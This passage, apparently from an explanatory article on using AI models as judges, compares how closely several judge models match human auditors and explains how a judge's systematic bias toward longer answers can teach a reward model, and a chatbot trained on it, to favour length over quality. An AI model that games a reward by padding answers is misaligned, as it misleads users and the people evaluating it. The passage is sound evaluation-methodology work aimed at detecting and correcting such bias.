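| Judge, simpler prompt | Average lean towards "relevant" (0–2 scale) | Average distance from the auditors' mean | Kendall's tau with the auditors' ranking |
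|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Sabiazinho-4 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

DeepSeek was closest to the auditors on single documents but ranked the systems least accurately. A bias that raises every system's score by about the same amount doesn't change their order. The judges ranked the systems less accurately by precision and recall in the first ten results, with tau between 0.77 and 0.87. The test had only 46 queries, and eight of the 15 systems were versions of the same keyword search, so small differences in tau aren't reliable.

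Correcting an average doesn't help a reward model, which learns from individual labels. The correction may show that a quarter of the judge's reported wins are false, but not which ones. For training, the kind of error therefore matters more than the total number of errors.

Suppose two judges each label 1,000 pairs of answers for training, and both are right 80% of the time. The first judge's mistakes are random. The second always picks the longer answer, so it is wrong on exactly the 200 pairs where the longer answer is worse.

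| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels when the better answer is longer | 80% | 100% |
| Correct labels when the worse answer is longer | 80% | 0% |
| Correct labels overall | 80% | 80% |

With enough data, a reward model can learn to prefer better answers from the first judge's labels, because most of them are correct for both kinds of pair. Random mistakes mainly increase the amount of data it needs. From the second judge's labels, it can learn to give longer answers higher scores. Training a chatbot on those scores would then reward longer answers, which would make the mistake more common than it was in the original data.

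Position bias is less dangerous if the team shuffles the order of the responses, because a reward model that scores one response at a time isn't given their positions and so can't learn to favour one. The bias then acts much like random noise, and asking the judge in both orders removes some of it. Shuffling doesn't stop a reward model from learning a preference for length, a confident tone or one company's style, because these are features of the response itself.

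For a leaderboard, a team can collect human labels on a random sample of each system's responses and use them to correct the AI judge's average score. For training, it also needs human labels on pairs where a suspected bias would favor the worse response, such as a long wrong answer over a short correct one. These pairs may be too rare in a random sample to affect the overall agreement score.
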